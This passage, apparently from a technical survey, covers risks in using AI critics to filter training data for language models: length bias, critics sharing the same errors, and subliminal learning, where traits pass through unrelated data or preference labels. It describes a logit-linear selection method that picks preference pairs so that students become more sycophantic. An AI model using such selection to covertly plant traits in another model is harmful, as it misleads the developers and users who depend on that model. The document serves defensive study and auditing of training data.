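One remedy is to change the loss. Ordinary DPO sums the log-probabilities of a response's tokens, so a long response can affect the loss more than a short one. Length-normalized DPO divides that sum by the number of tokens. Curci and colleagues used it, but most of their size-labelled data still gave disappointing results.

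For Olmo 3 Instruct, Ettinger and colleagues changed the data instead, using the 100-token limit on length differences mentioned earlier. They applied it only to chat and multi-turn conversations, since longer answers can help with reasoning.

The limit made the student's answers much shorter. It also lowered scores on some benchmarks after DPO, especially in mathematics, but in informal tests Ai2's staff almost always preferred the model with shorter answers. After reinforcement learning, the model trained with the limit performed better than the one trained without it, and its training was more stable. Ettinger and colleagues suggest that shorter answers made better use of the 8,000 tokens allowed per response at this stage, but they don't report a controlled test of that explanation.

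Limiting the length difference to 100 tokens reduces the bias but may not remove it. If the chosen response is 50 tokens longer in 80 percent of pairs, those pairs all pass, and the student can still learn that longer is better. A developer can fix this by also making the chosen response the longer one in only about half the pairs.

Length bias can persist when an open critic replaces GPT-4o. The fine-tuned critics of 2023 often chose a wrong response because it was longer or more fluent. But developers who train their own critic can try to reduce the bias. Kim and colleagues kept good and bad responses about equally long when they built Prometheus, and the usual weights for HelpSteer2's ratings subtract points for verbosity. Developers who use a closed critic are mostly limited to adjusting the prompt or correcting the data afterwards.

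### Critics that agree with each other but not with people

Critics can agree with one another because they are right or because they make the same mistakes. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) tried to tell these two causes apart in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*. They had 42 open and closed critics rate answers in Indian languages. Of these critics, 27 were versions of three open models that the researchers had trained, prompted with examples or recalibrated.

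The clearest results come from 1,182 answers that three people had rated independently. Five critics rated the same answers: DeepSeek R1, GPT-4, Grok 4, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 70B. The table shows the average correlation between pairs of raters.

| Quality rated | Two critics | Two people | A critic and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable language | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Made-up content | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
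| Meeting the task's requirements | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

On the first two qualities, critics agreed with each other about as well as people did, but critics agreed with people much less. If everyone had been judging the same thing and making independent mistakes, all three levels of agreement would have been similar, so the critics must have shared preferences that people did not. The gap was much smaller for the task's requirements, which raters could verify.

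Averaging several critics' ratings cancels their independent mistakes but not their shared ones. To measure how much averaging helps, Mukherjee and colleagues compared averages of critics' ratings with the mean rating of two people, and compared the third person's ratings with the same mean. They report the results as angles, where a smaller angle means closer agreement. The next table converts these angles to correlations.

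| Quality rated | One critic | Average of five critics | Estimated limit for more critics | One person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable language | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Made-up content | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Meeting the task's requirements | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Mukherjee and colleagues stress that, by their estimate, no number of these critics would match one person on the first two qualities. But the remaining gap is small, and five critics did far better than one, so a panel is still worth using if the developer can afford it.

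The results were worse for medical advice. When critics chose the better of two answers, they agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.45 but with people at only 0.13. The dataset merges its human raters into one pool, so it is unclear how well people agreed with each other on these questions.

Open and closed critics shared this weakness. On the medical answers, the best open critic's scores correlated with people's at 0.18, compared with 0.12 for OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5. That open critic was a trained version of the 24-billion-parameter Sarvam-M, with human-rated examples in its prompt. Fine-tuning made the open critics use a wider range of scores and changed which answers they preferred, but very little of that change was toward people's preferences. Critics did not favour answers from models in their own family.

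These results weaken any claim that an open critic can replace GPT-4 if the claim is based on agreement with GPT-4. A developer who chooses the critic with the highest agreement can end up with the less accurate one. Suppose GPT-4 gives the right verdict on 80 of 100 examples. An open critic that copies all its verdicts agrees with it on all 100 and is also right on 80. A critic that is right on 90 can agree with GPT-4 on at most 90 examples, and on as few as 70 if the two never make the same mistake.

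Agreement between critics is stronger evidence that they are right when the criteria are easy to verify. GLM-5.2 and GPT-6 Sol agreed on 91 of 100 attempts in the delegation study described earlier, where some criteria, such as whether an agent opened a protected file, require little subjective judgment. The same level of agreement on whether a reply is empathetic would be much weaker evidence that they were right. Keeping only examples on which several critics agree, as Sun and colleagues did for OS-Shepherd, still leaves mistakes that all the critics share in the data.

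### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A filter can only remove problems that its critic can detect. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues showed that a teacher model can pass on a trait through data that seem unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues describe the experiment in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026). The developer tells the teacher that it loves owls and has it continue sequences of numbers. A program discards any completion that contains anything but numbers. A student model trained on the remaining completions often answers "owl" when asked for its favourite animal.

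Cloud and colleagues concluded that the teacher and student had to share a base model. As *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarizes the reasoning, when two models start from the same weights, training the student on the teacher's output moves the student's weights toward the teacher's. This can also give the student other traits of the teacher's.

Studies from 2026 suggest that a shared base model matters a great deal but isn't necessary. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), a Qwen student trained on numbers from an OLMo teacher picked up none of three animal preferences. Tang and colleagues tested many more combinations of small models and counted the students with a stronger preference than every control student.

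| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Researchers also disagree about how fragile the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that it depended on the size of the adapter used in training and disappeared when all the weights were trained. It also usually weakened or vanished when the system prompt changed between training and testing. Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each adapter size and found that smaller adapters consistently transferred more. With about 26,000 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with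 the smallest adapter named the cat 87 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for a student with all its weights trained. Training all the weights could also pass on the trait, but only with far more data. Since instruction datasets can have millions of examples, a developer can't assume that training all the weights is safe.

The effect extends beyond numbers and animals. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen3.6 teacher was fine-tuned to count letters and then answered ordinary Alpaca instructions. After filtering, another copy of the model was trained on 11,000 of those answers, and its letter-counting accuracy rose by 16.8 points. A control student trained on answers from a teacher without that fine-tuning did not improve.

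Feng and colleagues also discuss experiments in which students from other model families picked up a teacher's preference, such as one for the United Kingdom, from its ordinary answers. An AI judge that knew which preference to look for had already screened those answers. Later studies found that the answers still contained subtle traces of the preference, which people and models could often identify. This is a more familiar kind of failure, since a better critic might have caught the traces.

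### Can a critic's verdicts carry a hidden trait?

In these experiments, the student trains on text that a teacher wrote, but a critic writes nothing that the student imitates. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a neutral copy of Qwen2.5-7B wrote five number sequences for each prompt. A second copy, told that it loved a certain animal, supplied only the preference labels. Training on these labels raised the student's preference for the animal, and training on swapped labels lowered it, though the effect was weak for pandas. The labels came from comparing the second copy's probabilities with and without the instruction about the animal, which ordinary filtering doesn't do.

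*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) used a more realistic method. A student with 1 or 1.7 billion parameters wrote numbers or invented syllables, and its only reward was a judge's full score. The judge was the student's own base model with a preference for one animal. Transfer was detectable in 18 of 46 settings, but a typical shift changed the relative likelihood of two animal names by only about 7 percent. The students' actual answers rarely changed.

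Kim and Choi found no transfer in any single setting when the judge came from another family or was a larger model, even one from the student's own family. Those judges still had the preference, but they rewarded different strings, which did not move the student in the same direction. In a separate test, Kim and Choi gave judges a preference for rude, harsh or persuasive answers. Six of 12 settings showed transfer at the end of training, though in two of them the student moved away from the judge's preference.

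An open critic can therefore make this problem worse. A closed model rarely shares its starting weights with an open student, but a developer might well use the same Qwen model as both the critic and the student's starting point. The risk seems small for a critic with no planted trait, and developers can easily avoid it by choosing a critic from another family.

Using another family doesn't protect against a filter that selects for a trait directly. Logit-linear selection does this by choosing from existing preference pairs. A model scores each pair by how much an added instruction $s$, such as one to flatter the user, strengthens its preference for the chosen response $r^+$ over the rejected response $r^-$:

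$$w = \big[\log \pi(r^+ \mid p, s) - \log \pi(r^- \mid p, s)\big] - \big[\log \pi(r^+ \mid p) - \log \pi(r^- \mid p)\big]$$

Here $p$ is the prompt and $\pi$ is the probability that the scoring model gives to a response. If the gap between the two log-probabilities is 2 without the instruction and 5 with it, $w$ is 3. The method keeps the pairs with the highest scores.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) used OLMo 2 1B in this way to select 25,000 of 740,000 pairs. Every student trained on those pairs, including models from other families, became more sycophantic than one trained on a random selection. The selection was deliberate, but a critic with an unnoticed bias toward flattery could skew a dataset in the same direction just by choosing which pairs to keep.

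### Checks on a filter

Several of these errors depend on how the models are related, so a developer should first list the teacher, the critic, the evaluator and the student's base model, along with any models their developers say they learned from. The evaluator should come from a different family than the teacher and the critic, and the critic should not share a base model with the student. Li and colleagues' results support the first rule, and Kim and Choi's support the second. But critics from different companies can make the same mistakes. In Mukherjee and colleagues' study, the critics in each of the three pairs with the most similar scores came from different companies.

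The developer therefore also needs human ratings. Mukherjee and colleagues recommend reporting three figures together: agreement among critics, agreement among people, and agreement between critics and people. At least three people should rate each example, so that the developer can hold one out and see whether the critic agrees with the other two as well as that person does. If the critic falls short, Mukherjee and colleagues suggest adding human-rated examples to its prompt before adding more critics. The developer can also use ratings to correct a known bias, as in Li and colleagues' contextual calibration.

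Mukherjee and colleagues had between 60 and 300 examples per language, which they considered too few to compare critics' angles language by language. A developer who filters data in eight languages can't rely on a few hundred ratings in total.

People should read some of the dropped examples as well as the kept ones, because the kept ones show which errors got through but not what the student will miss. If people read 200 randomly chosen dropped examples and consider 30 of them good, between 11 and 21 percent of everything the critic dropped was probably dropped by mistake. Comparing drop rates by subject takes even less work. In the AlpaGasus data, a simple search for the names of programming languages showed that ChatGPT had removed a larger share of the coding examples than of the others. There is less evidence on whether such audits lead to better students.

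A developer can also test a filter by training the kind of style classifier that Curci and colleagues used to predict, from superficial features alone, which examples the critic kept. If it predicts well, the critic may be rewarding those features, although good answers may also differ from bad ones in style. For preference pairs, the student's accuracy during training provides another clue. Curci and colleagues found that when all the pairs came from the same two models, students learned to tell chosen from rejected responses about 27 points more accurately but did worse on benchmarks. High accuracy in training without better results elsewhere suggests that the student has found a shortcut.

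Hidden traits are harder to check for because reading the examples may reveal nothing. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* tests SALVE, a method that searches for a written prompt that would explain the data. On the pairs selected for sycophancy, the recovered prompts often named the trait. A developer can run SALVE on the kept examples and on a random sample from the same pool, then compare the results. Researchers have so far tested it on traits they planted, so a clean result doesn't rule out a weaker, unintended bias.
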